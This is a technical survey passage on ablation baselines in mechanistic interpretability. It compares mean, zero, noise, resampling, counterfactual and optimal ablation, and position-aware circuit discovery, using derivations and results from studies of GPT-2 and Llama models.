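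Labels also allow a mean from one kind of text to be used in another. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies subject–verb agreement, the choice between forms like "is" and "are". It takes the mean output of an MLP at the subject in template sentences and substitutes it at the subject, both in the templates and in sentence openings from Wikipedia. For the MLP in layer 0, this raised the loss on the verb by about 0.82 nats in both kinds of text, equivalent to dividing the verb's probability by about 2.3. For the MLP in layer 5, the loss hardly changed. A mean from the right position can therefore still raise the loss considerably if the component carries information that the model needs, as an ablation should.

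Labelling tokens by role leaves most of the prompt unlabelled, and in some tasks no labelling would work. *InversionView* (2024) gives the example of a model that counts characters, where the relevant characters are in different places in each input. One can describe either a single circuit in which all positions feed into one complicated node, or a different circuit for each input. *InversionView* finds neither satisfactory, because the single circuit would reveal little about the algorithm, and someone would still have to work out what the separate circuits have in common.

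### Schemas for spans of varying length

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) extends labelled roles to the whole prompt. Its schema divides each prompt into consecutive labelled spans, which can have any number of tokens. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the span labelled as the subject is "war". In another prompt it is "Black Plague", which has more tokens.

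A schema with *k* spans defines an abstract graph that looks like the model's graph for a prompt of *k* tokens. The method scores every edge at every position in the real prompts. It then adds up the scores of all edges that run between the same two spans, averages the totals over the prompts, and builds a circuit from the highest-scoring edges of the abstract graph. To test the circuit on a prompt, it keeps all the corresponding edges between individual tokens and ablates the rest.

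Haklay and colleagues designed schemas to find circuits, but the same labels could also be used to take a mean for each span. This would be a middle option between a mean at each position and a mean over all positions. It would keep the differences between spans but remove those between positions within a span, so each word of a three-word subject would get the same value.

Writing schemas by hand takes time and knowledge of the task, so Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write them. Claude drafted a schema from each of three groups of five example prompts, then merged the drafts into one. If the merged schema fit fewer than 80% of the examples, the process started again. The circuits improved when the researchers also told Claude which tokens most influenced the output of the model under study. With this information, Claude's schemas led to circuits about as faithful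 as those from schemas written by people.

The greater-than task shows why the extra information about influence helps. The prompt is a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a number above 41. The automatic schema separated "17" from "41" in the starting year, as the human version did, only when it included that information. Otherwise it put all four digits into one span.

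A schema's spans must come in the same order in every prompt. IOI prompts don't meet this requirement, because the name that should be predicted comes first in some and second in others, so Haklay and colleagues had to split the data and write a schema for each order. A single schema could cover all the prompts if it put both names into one span, but it would mix the signals from two names that the model must tell apart to do the task.

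### What goes wrong when a search ignores position

Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit specifies token positions, but most automated searches keep or remove each edge at all positions together. They estimate how much ablating an edge would change the output, often with a fast approximation called attribution patching, and add up the estimates over all positions. Haklay and colleagues identify two ways this sum can be misleading.

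When an edge's scores are summed over positions, scores with opposite signs can cancel. An edge that scores +6 at one position and −5 at another has a total of 1, and ranks below an edge that scores 2 at a single position and 0 elsewhere. The sum can also overestimate edges with small effects at many positions. An edge that scores 0.5 at each of 15 positions has a total of 7.5, more than an edge that scores 6 at one position and 0 elsewhere.

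To see how often this happens, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI in several ways. To measure cancellation, they compared ranking by the sum of signed scores over positions with ranking by the sum of absolute values. To measure overestimation, they compared ranking by the sum of absolute values with ranking by the largest absolute value at any position. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to three subsets of the data. The table gives the percentage of top-ranked edges that differ between two rankings.

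| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Changing how scores are added up therefore alters about one in six of the top 1% of edges, over four times as many as changing the data does. The effect is largest among the highest-ranked edges, which are the ones a small circuit would contain.

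These figures show that the rankings differ, but not that the sum is wrong. The sum could even be defended in the case of overestimation, because if a circuit has to keep an edge at all positions or none, the edge's total effect over all positions may be the right thing to measure. The performance of the resulting circuits is better evidence.

Haklay and colleagues tested circuits on the greater-than task and IOI in GPT-2 small, and on IOI and Winobias in Llama-3-8B. Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes affect which person a model links a pronoun to. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to measure how often the circuit's top prediction matched the full model's. In all four cases, position-aware circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that don't distinguish positions. On the greater-than task, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges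 for similar faithfulness.

Part of this gain follows from how the circuits are defined. A circuit without positions has to include each of its edges at every position, even if only one position uses it. Separating positions also makes the search harder because there are more edges to choose from. For IOI prompts with the correct name first, the graph of GPT-2 small has about 593,000 edges on average when positions are separate, compared with 32,491 when they are not. However, the smaller circuits are also more informative, since they show where in the prompt each step takes place.

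Separating positions doesn't always change the results so much. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared edge scores for different groups of inputs in five models, on prompts with five positions. The cosine similarity between groups, which is 1 for identical patterns of scores, was 0.948–0.987 with scores summed over positions and 0.949–0.982 with positions kept separate. The paper cautions that cancellation could affect the summed figures and leaves a position-aware circuit search to future work.

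### Positions averaged over and positions ablated

Which mean to use and which positions to ablate are separate choices. Miller and colleagues list both among the six choices that define an ablation experiment. A researcher could use a pooled mean at one token or position-wise means at every token, and a description such as "we mean-ablated the head" specifies neither choice.

Published experiments combine them in different ways:

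| Experiment | One mean for each | Where it replaces the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, IOI circuit | position within a template | every position of a head, except those the circuit includes |
| Li and Janson, single components | position, with later positions pooled | every position, without effect at the first |
| Naganna and colleagues, arithmetic neurons | distance from the final token | every position |
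| *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, single MLPs | labelled role (the subject) | the subject only |

In the test of the IOI circuit, a head that detects the repeated name runs normally at the second "John" and outputs its mean at all other tokens. Miller and colleagues found that ablating every position instead lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

Ablating a component at a single position tests whether the model needs what the component computes at that token. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* uses this to find where a model stores its judgement of an answer it has just given. The experiment replaces activations at one position in one layer at a time, with 1,000 trials for each combination. The five positions tested include the last token of the answer and the line break after it. If the model becomes worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, that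 position was necessary in that layer.

Leaving positions out of the analysis needs its own evidence. In the agreement study, the circuit excludes the two positions where the template has the word "the". The researchers first checked that attribution scores at those positions were low and that none of the relevant heads moved information from them to the position where the model predicts the verb. Without such a check, a circuit could seem complete because activations at the excluded positions still supplied part of the computation.

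## How do zero, noise and resampled values differ from the mean?

Mean ablation removes the variation in a component's output and keeps the average. Zero ablation removes the average as well. Adding noise leaves part of the original signal in place, while resampling replaces the prompt's details with those of another input.

### Zero ablation

Setting a head's output to zero requires no reference inputs, and anyone who repeats the experiment will substitute the same value.

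With zero ablation, later components may treat the zero as a signal. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, point out that zero can be a highly unusual output for a component. If a head's output in one coordinate always lies between 4.5 and 5.5, with an average of 5, then zero is ten times as far from the average as the most extreme normal value. They argue that substituting the mean comes closer to withholding the value, because the mean is the most general estimate of an unknown value.

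Li and colleagues used both zero and mean ablation to make GPT-2 small produce less toxic text. They counted one input per head, which gives a graph of 11,611 edges, and trained a mask to choose which edges to ablate. With zero ablation, the mask removed 12 edges, and the average toxicity of the model's replies to toxic prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 1. With mean ablation, it removed 84 edges, and toxicity fell to 0.280. Zeroing an edge probably does more damage than setting it to its mean, so fewer edges were enough. But the two runs also weighted the toxic text differently, so the results don't isolate the effect of the baseline.

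Zeroing everything outside a circuit can also make the circuit look better than it is. Some components lower the logit of the token the model finally chooses, and zeroing removes those that lie outside the circuit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the token's logit can then be higher than in the intact model. Its circuits preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases with zero ablation and 3% with resampling, and it describes zero as both the most favourable baseline and the least informative. Mean ablation keeps the part of these components' output that is constant across the reference inputs.

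Zero has a clearer meaning in models trained with dropout, a method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. Li and Janson explain that the model then learns to treat a zero as missing information, so zero ablation measures only the effect of deletion. But dropout also encourages several components to do the same work, since any one of them may be missing. This makes it harder to identify which components perform a task.

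*Thinking Sparks!* tested whether benchmark performance depends on particular groups of heads. It used zero ablation because the versions of mean ablation it tried hardly distinguished one group from another. It treats a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs the heads, but not as an accurate measure of what they contribute.

### Gaussian noise

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used noise to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

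1. In the clean run, they record all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random numbers from a normal distribution to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle".
3. In the restored run, they add noise again but reset one activation to its value from the clean run.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the third run, the restored activation probably carried information about the subject that the model uses. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

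Causal tracing adds noise to the embeddings instead of replacing a component's activation with its mean, so the noise reaches every component that uses the embeddings. It also tests which activations restore the behaviour, whereas mean ablation tests which ones are necessary for it.

Noise also removes less information than it appears to. Meng and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, so in any single coordinate the noisy value has a correlation of only 1/√10, or 0.32, with the original. But if the 1,600 coordinates of a GPT-2 XL embedding varied independently, two typical embeddings would be about 57 embedding standard deviations apart, while the noise along the line between them would have a standard deviation of only 3 in the same units. A classifier with access to all the embeddings could then still identify the token almost every time. Real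 embeddings are less spread out than this, but the calculation suggests that noise works largely by disrupting the model's computation rather than by removing the information. Li and Janson class it as a partial ablation because the noisy value still depends on the input.

The results are sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right completion.

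Zhang and Nanda compared noise with substituting another subject of the same length, for example "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", which keeps the corrupted prompt an ordinary sentence. With noise, the effect of restoring MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16. With substitution there was hardly any peak, and the highest effect was only a fifth to a half as large. They don't conclude that the noise results are false. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, substitution gave the sharper peak.

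Their IOI experiments give more direct evidence of what noise does inside a model. They corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary", and measured the attention of the heads that copy a name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Changing "John" to "Mary" keeps the same attention pattern but swaps the names' roles, while noise splits the attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other.

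Zhang and Nanda interpret the divided attention as a sign of a disrupted mechanism. This is weak evidence on its own, because attention would also be divided if the model had merely lost the information about which name is repeated. Their next test gives stronger evidence. They restored the heads that normally direct this attention to the correct name. This fully recovered the logit difference after the change of name (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but brought it to only 0.49 after noise, so the noise must also have damaged something else that the name-copying heads depend on. A first-layer head that helps detect the repetition also seemed to work against the right answer, perhaps because it takes its input directly from the noisy embeddings.

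Zhang and Nanda recommend noise only when no suitable replacement tokens exist, but researchers still use it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing, with noise at three standard deviations, to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Computing gradients and disabling MLPs both supported the locations that causal tracing found.

Another kind of noise baseline replaces a component's output instead of adding to it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which searches for heads that take over when others fail, draws each coordinate from a normal distribution with the head's own mean and standard deviation. This is a total ablation because the replacement contains no information about the prompt. The method is closer to resampling than to the noise in causal tracing.

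### Two operations called resampling

Papers use "resample ablation" for two different operations. In *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of a model that Redwood Research published in 2022, the replacement activation comes from an input drawn at random from the dataset. Li and Janson use the term the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda, like Li and Subramani, use it for replacing an activation with the one from a corrupted version of the same prompt. Here the term means only replacement with an activation from a randomly drawn input.

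The invented head from the comparison of reference distributions has three coordinates, indicating that a name is coming, which name it is, and whether a name is repeated. Suppose it outputs (2, +1, 1) on a prompt whose right answer is "Mary".

| Baseline | Value substituted | Name indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over IOI prompts | (2, 0, 1) | neither |
| Resample ablation over IOI prompts | (2, +1, 1) or (2, −1, 1), equally often | "Mary" or "John" |
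| Counterfactual patching, "Mary" repeated instead of "John" | (2, −1, 1) | always "John" |

A random draw removes all information about the current prompt from the component's output, because the draw doesn't depend on that prompt. It keeps the component's usual range of values and inserts details of another prompt, which in this example are right by chance half the time.

A researcher who resamples several components must also decide whether to take the replacement activations from one input or from separate inputs. *Causal scrubbing* allows either. Using one input keeps the replacement activations consistent with each other, while using separate inputs tests the stronger claim that even the relations between them don't matter. By default, the method uses one input for unimportant components that feed the same later component, and separate inputs otherwise. *Causal scrubbing* argues in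 its appendix against sampling every component separately, partly because there are many ways to divide a model into components, and each would give a different test.

Resampling also depends on which token positions the activations come from. *Conditional Co-Ablation* draws its resampled activations from all positions in 96 prompts, so a head's output at the last token may be replaced by its output at the first. A pooled mean similarly combines activations from all positions.

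Counterfactual patching removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It doesn't find components that recognise a political leader or indicate that the answer is a country, because their outputs are the same on both prompts. This is useful for studying one step of a computation, and different pairs isolate different steps. For example, patching activations from the Italian translation into "The Colosseum is in" can show where a model represents the prompt's language.

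Li and Janson also class counterfactual patching as a partial ablation, because the replacement depends on the prompt being tested. They note that suitable prompt pairs are difficult or impossible to construct for some tasks.

### How resampling is related to the mean

Mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the model once, whereas resample ablation runs the model on individual activations and then averages the scores. How much the results differ depends on how curved the score is as a function of the activation.

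Let *g(z)* be the score on a fixed prompt when the component's output is set to *z*, and let *Z* be a random draw from the reference distribution, with mean *μ* and covariance matrix *S*. The second-order Taylor approximation of *g* around the mean is

$$g(z) \approx g(\mu) + \nabla g(\mu)^\top (z-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu)^\top H (z-\mu),$$

where ∇*g*(*μ*) is the gradient and *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at *μ*. Now average over the draws. The deviation *Z* − *μ* averages to zero, so the middle term disappears. In the last term, the product of any two deviations averages to the corresponding entry of *S*, which leaves

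$$\mathbb{E}[g(Z)] \approx g(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(HS).$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term on the right is the score under mean ablation, and the second approximates the difference that resampling makes.

If the researcher instead substitutes the average of *n* independent draws, its covariance is *S*/*n*, and the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[g(\bar{Z}_n)] \approx g(\mu) + \frac{1}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(HS).$$

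Resampling is the case *n* = 1. Averaging over seven prompts leaves a seventh of the difference between the average resampling score and the exact-mean score, and averaging over 100 leaves a hundredth. For example, suppose the name coordinate *z* is +1 or −1 equally often and the score is 3 − *z*². The score is 3 with the exact mean, 2 with resampling and 2.86 on average with a seven-prompt mean. If the trace is also negative for the logit difference of the IOI circuit, this explains why Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rose with the number of reference prompts and was lower with resampling than with the mean.

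When *g* is linear, *H* is zero and the two methods have the same expected score. Individual resampled runs still vary, so resampling needs more runs for an equally precise estimate. Li and Janson add that if the rest of the model is linear in the activation, the mean is also the constant that minimizes the squared distance between the ablated and intact outputs.

When the loss is convex in the activation, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, Jensen's inequality gives

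$$\mathbb{E}[L(Z)] \ge L(\mu).$$

The expected loss under resampling is then at least as high as under mean ablation. This result is exact and doesn't depend on the Taylor approximation.

Whether resampling and mean ablation agree can depend on the measure. After the last layer's MLP, only the final rescaling of the residual stream and a linear map remain before the logits. If the rescaling is held fixed, the logits are linear in the MLP's output, and so is the logit difference. The standard training loss, the negative log probability of the correct token, is convex in the logits and so also convex in that output. Resampling the output would therefore give the same average logit difference as replacing it with the mean, but a higher average loss.

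For example, suppose this MLP alone decides between two answers. It makes the logit difference +*k* when it favours the right answer and −*k* when it favours the wrong one, and a random draw is equally likely to do either. The average logit difference is zero with both baselines, but the losses differ:

| *k* | Loss with the mean | Loss with resampling | Second-order estimate for resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
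| 1 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 2.02 | 2.69 |

### Where the approximation fails

The last column of the table shows that the estimate is accurate when the activations stay close to their mean, but much too high when they vary widely. It can also be too low in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If the score is zero up to *z* = 0.5 and then rises with slope 1, the Hessian at *z* = 0 is zero and the formula predicts no difference, but draws of +1 and −1 give an average score of 0.25.

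Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, provide some evidence of how curved real models are. They patched corrupted activations into clean runs and clean activations into corrupted runs. If the output were linear in the activations, the two directions would give every head the same effect. The difference between them equals

$$\delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

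where *δ*<sub>M</sub> is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, *δ*<sub>B</sub> is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and *H̄* is the Hessian averaged over the region between the runs.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, the two directions gave similar rankings of the heads when the corrupted prompt only exchanged the names, with a rank correlation of 0.919. The correlation was 0.509 with three unrelated names, which change the activations more, and it fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A linear approximation would therefore be poor for many comparisons researchers make.

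The second-order approximation may do better. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the difference grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as it would if the Hessian were nearly constant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* provides a second, indirect check. Its normally distributed replacements match the mean and variance of each coordinate, so the formula predicts nearly the same result as for resampling, apart from the effect of correlations between coordinates. When the study ranked heads by ablating them one at a time, the two baselines were about equally good at finding backup heads for IOI, scoring 0.70 and 0.69, while the mean scored 0.75. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These results for single heads don't show that the approximation holds when a researcher replaces hundreds of activations.

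When several components are ablated at once, *z* contains all their outputs and *S* includes the covariances between them. Drawing every activation from the same input keeps these covariances, while drawing each component's activation independently sets them to zero. The two versions of resampling therefore have the same mean but can have different expected scores. For components before the last MLP, no general rule gives the sign of the extra term, because their outputs pass through at least one more MLP and often through attention heads, which don't preserve convexity.

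The derivation doesn't apply to counterfactual patching. The paired prompt depends on the prompt under test, so its activations' deviation from the mean doesn't average to zero for that prompt. Even a linear score can therefore differ from the score under mean ablation.

### Three objections to zero and mean ablation

Resampling is the stricter test when the loss is convex, but it isn't necessarily the right one. *Causal scrubbing* gives three reasons in its appendix for preferring resampling when the claim is that a component doesn't matter. Gao and colleagues answered these arguments to defend their use of mean ablation on their weight-sparse models.

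The first objection to zero and mean ablation is that they take the model off its usual distribution in an unprincipled way. The mean of a set of activations may not resemble any of them. In the invented example, the name coordinate is always +1 or −1, so the head never outputs the mean, 0.

Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the components outside it. They argue that even then, unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they improve it, so a circuit that passes the test does so in spite of them. This is plausible as a general tendency, but there are exceptions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that assigns inputs to class A if three ReLU units have a positive total. On real inputs from class A, the first or second unit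 is active and the third never is. When the researchers add the difference between the two class averages to the activations from two class B inputs, the network chooses class A for both, as intended. The totals are 0.5 and 0.25, which also occur on real inputs from class A. For the first input, however, the whole total comes from the third unit. The intervention appears to confirm an explanation while using a pathway that the network never uses for real inputs.

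Resampling can also produce combinations of values that never occur naturally. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with two coordinates that always lie within a circle of radius *r*. Taking the first coordinate from the point (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle, at 1.41*r* from the centre, even though each value occurs on its own. Li and Janson make a similar point about components. They argue that the activations in a layer are so closely related that one neuron's value can nearly always be worked out from the others, so almost any replacement produces an unnatural combination. In their view, the important question is whether the replacement passes misleading information to later computation.

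*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests for such cases directly by modifying a real model to include pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. Methods for detecting harmful interventions can then be judged against a known answer.

The second objection is that zero and mean ablation can change performance unpredictably. The appendix gives the example of a model that predicts a number, and predicts a larger one when a module that is unimportant on the data under study is set to its mean. If the model's predictions on those data are usually too high, ablation makes performance worse and the module looks important, whereas if they are usually too low, ablation improves performance. Random draws avoid both errors, because replacing one of the module's real values with another doesn't change the answer.

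Gao and colleagues argue that such effects probably add variance and make circuits look worse on average, but are unlikely to make them look better than they are. This argument is more convincing for mean ablation than for zero ablation, because zero ablation can systematically favour the circuit, as with the higher logits in *Through the Looking Glass*.

The third objection is that a constant removes variation that the model may depend on. *Causal scrubbing* illustrates this with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, in a model trained with dropout. The model normally computes its answer from M1 and M2. When dropout disables M2, the model uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's mean output is zero, both zero and mean ablation of M2 make the model switch to M3, so performance hardly changes and M2 seems irrelevant. With resample ablation, M2 still appears to be working, so the model keeps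 using it and performs much worse because M2's output now carries information about the wrong input. The paper's appendix describes the example as somewhat unrealistic.

Mean ablation correctly shows that the model can work without M2, but it also makes M2 look unused when the model normally uses it. This objection is serious if the circuit is meant to describe the model's usual computation.

Gao and colleagues tried to make this problem less likely by also ablating the circuit, which severely reduced performance. That check might not be enough in the three-module example. A search with mean ablation could select M1 and M3 as the circuit, and ablating both would harm the model because it needs M1. The circuit would then pass the check even though M3 is normally idle.

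### The drawbacks of resampled values

Only part of the extra loss under resampling is evidence that the component matters. Li and Janson describe a model that relies entirely on one component to choose between two labels. Without the component's information, the best prediction would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If resampling instead gives the component an activation from an input with the other label, the model assigns the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. The missing information accounts for only the loss of 0.69. The rest comes from false information that the researcher inserted, even though the inserted value was an ordinary activation.

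Inserted information can also affect conclusions about what a circuit does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that, under resample ablation, circuits did slightly better on the group of inputs used to find them, which suggested that each was specialised. This advantage was statistically significant in every model tested. It disappeared with zero ablation, reversing in two models, and was not significant in any model with mean ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation. The mean-ablation result is only limited support for this conclusion, since p-values of 0.09 to 0.21 don't rule out a small effect.

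Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that it was much harder for their circuits to pass with random draws than with the mean. They consider the mean a less rigorous test but accept this. With counterfactual patching, by contrast, good scores were too easy to get.

For example, in one task the model is given Python code that creates a variable as either a set or a string, and must later predict whether ".add" or "+=" follows the variable's name. The circuit first copies the name to the place where the code creates the variable. At the end of the prompt, it uses the name to find that place again and retrieve the type. The two prompts in a pair use the same name and differ only in the type. Patching from one to the other therefore leaves every ablated component with the correct name, so a circuit can omit the step that copies it and still pass.

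A mean over many programs doesn't contain the particular name, so a circuit tested with it has to include the copying step. Paired prompts can also test this step if the name changes along with the type. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploring what single components do, but a wide range of prompts for confirming a circuit, so that every variable the circuit is supposed to process changes.

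## Can the replacement value be learned?

Researchers choose zero or the mean without checking how well the model performs with it. They can instead search for the constant that reduces performance the least. Li and Janson call this optimal ablation. They argue that it measures a component's importance better than other baselines, because any baseline that does more damage than necessary adds error to the measurement.

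### What the method is meant to measure

Li and Janson begin by asking how well the model could have performed, at best, on a task without the component. They turn each part of this question into a condition.

They measure performance by the KL divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's. The intact model's loss is then zero, so the component's importance Δ, which they call the ablation loss gap, is the ablated model's average divergence. Scoring against correct answers would take more data, because a text has only one next token at each point, whereas the intact model gives a probability for every possible token.

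The question is about a particular model, so the researcher may change the component's value but no other part of the network. The model must also run without the component's information about the input, so the method must be a total ablation, which replaces the component's output with a value *R*, fixed or random, that is statistically independent of the input *X*. Zero, mean and resample ablation are all total ablations.

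Optimal ablation differs from these three in using the best replacement value. All total ablations remove everything the component carried about the input, so if one does more damage than another, the missing information can't explain the difference.

Li and Janson attribute the difference to the misleading information that a replacement value can insert, which they call spoofing. They want to measure only deletion, the loss of the component's own information, so they look for the replacement value that causes the least spoofing.

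### The optimal constant and the proof

Let $M_A(x, a)$ be the model's output on input *x* when component *A* has the value *a*. The expected loss with that value is

$$\ell(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\right)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of task inputs and $\mathcal{L}$ compares the ablated output with the intact one. The optimal constant is the value that minimises this loss:

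$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ell(a).$$

No total ablation can have a lower expected loss. Suppose a method draws its replacement *R* from some distribution. Since *R* is independent of the input, the inputs still follow $\mathcal{D}$ whichever value the method draws, so the expected loss given *R* = *a* is ℓ(*a*). The method's overall loss is the average of these values, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

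$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[\ell(R)\right] \ge \min_a \ell(a) = \ell(a^*).$$

The proof requires *R* to be independent of the input. If *R* varied with the input, the value *a* could be more common with some inputs than with others, and the loss given *R* = *a* would no longer be ℓ(*a*). Counterfactual patching, which isn't a total ablation, can therefore have a lower loss than the optimal constant.

For total ablations, Li and Janson conclude that any loss above the optimal loss comes entirely from spoofing. Spoofing can also contribute to the optimal loss itself. If a component always sends a strong and exact signal, there may be no neutral value, so any constant would cause some spoofing.

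The guarantee doesn't cover Li and Janson's tests of whole circuits, which compared the same constant at every position with a separate mean for each position. The constant gave lower loss, but this result is experimental and doesn't follow from the proof, because a set of position-wise means isn't a single constant.

### How to find the constant

The optimal constant has no exact formula, so Li and Janson search for it with gradient descent. They start from the mean over task prompts, run the ablated model on small batches of inputs, and repeatedly adjust the constant to lower the loss. For attention heads, they fit the 64 numbers that a head in GPT-2 small computes before a weight matrix maps them to the residual stream's 768 dimensions. The constant can then only add to the residual stream in directions the head itself can write to.

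When Li and Janson ablate everything outside a circuit, they fit all the constants together. Each node has one constant, which replaces its output on every outgoing edge they cut. A separate constant for each edge would also contain no information about the input, but it would require many more parameters and might let the model do computations it couldn't do before. The best constants depend on what else is ablated, so each circuit needs its own fit. Li and Janson used 10,000 batches per circuit, whereas mean ablation can use the same set of means for any circuit.

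The mean is a sensible starting point because it is the constant that minimizes squared error when the rest of the model is linear in the activation. Li and Janson warn that the mean could be an arbitrarily poor choice in a highly nonlinear model.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a study of how to shrink networks by removing units, gives an approximate formula that shows how the optimal constant differs from the mean. Let $a_s$ be a unit's activation on sample *s*, and let $g_s$ and $h_s$ be the slope and curvature of the loss at that activation. If the loss is roughly quadratic and the total curvature is positive, the best constant is

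$$c^* = \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s}{\sum_s h_s} - \frac{\sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s}.$$

The first term is a weighted mean that gives more weight to samples where the loss is more sensitive to the unit's value. The second term corrects for the slope of the loss. With Li and Janson's loss, this correction is zero for a single unit, because the intact activation gives the lowest possible loss and so the slope there is zero. The optimal constant is then approximately the weighted mean, which equals the ordinary mean if sensitivity is unrelated to the activation.

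For example, suppose a unit outputs +1 on half the prompts, where the curvature is 4, and −1 on the other half, where the curvature is 1. The ordinary mean is 0, but the best constant is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.6. The loss on a prompt is half the curvature times the squared error. The average loss is 1.25 with the mean and 0.80 with the best constant, so over a third of the damage from mean ablation is avoidable.

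### Results on IOI

The table compares the baselines in Li and Janson's single-component tests on IOI. Their counterfactual prompts replace the names with random distinct ones.

| Baseline | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a percentage of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
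| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual patching | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

If all the extra loss is spoofing, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the loss from mean ablation for the median component, and nearly nine tenths of the loss from zero ablation. The averages differ even more, with the optimal gap averaging only 9% of the mean-ablation gap and 12% of the gap from counterfactual patching. Averages depend heavily on the few components with large losses, so the choice of baseline seems to matter most for the components that look most important.

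Li and Janson treat the correlation of 0.907 as support for their method because they regard counterfactual patching as the best earlier measure of deletion. Its prompts differ in only a few tokens, which limits contradictory signals. The correlation is reasonable evidence about the ranking of components, but not much evidence of how large the losses are. In their conference slides, Li and Janson argue that spoofing inflates the loss from counterfactual patching too. They reason that it removes less information than optimal ablation but causes a higher loss, so missing information can't explain the extra loss.

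The differences are also large for whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits separately under each baseline. At 1,000 edges, the loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual patching, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. The advantage was even larger for smaller circuits.

They also compared these circuits with the ones researchers had found by hand for IOI and the greater-than task. With the other baselines, the search found circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found ones and 84–85% lower loss on IOI and 70–84% lower loss on greater-than. With optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size as the hand-found ones had only 29% lower loss on IOI and 42% lower loss on greater-than.

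Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation. The circuits found by hand come from detailed study of the model, so they probably contain the important components. If they score far below the best circuits on some measure, that measure may be reflecting spoofing from the ablated components.

Another possible explanation is that fitted constants compensate for parts that the hand-found circuits lack, which would make incomplete circuits look closer to the best ones. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, because both predict a smaller difference.

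### Peak ablation

A researcher can also choose a constant from the distribution of activations, without gradient descent. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common value. They sort the neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin.

Their reasoning is similar to Li and Janson's. They suppose that a neuron has a default value, usually near zero, when the input contains nothing relevant to it. Ablation removes the neuron's information and also adds noise, which grows with the distance between the replacement value and the default. For a neuron with a skewed distribution, the peak may be closer to the default than the mean is.

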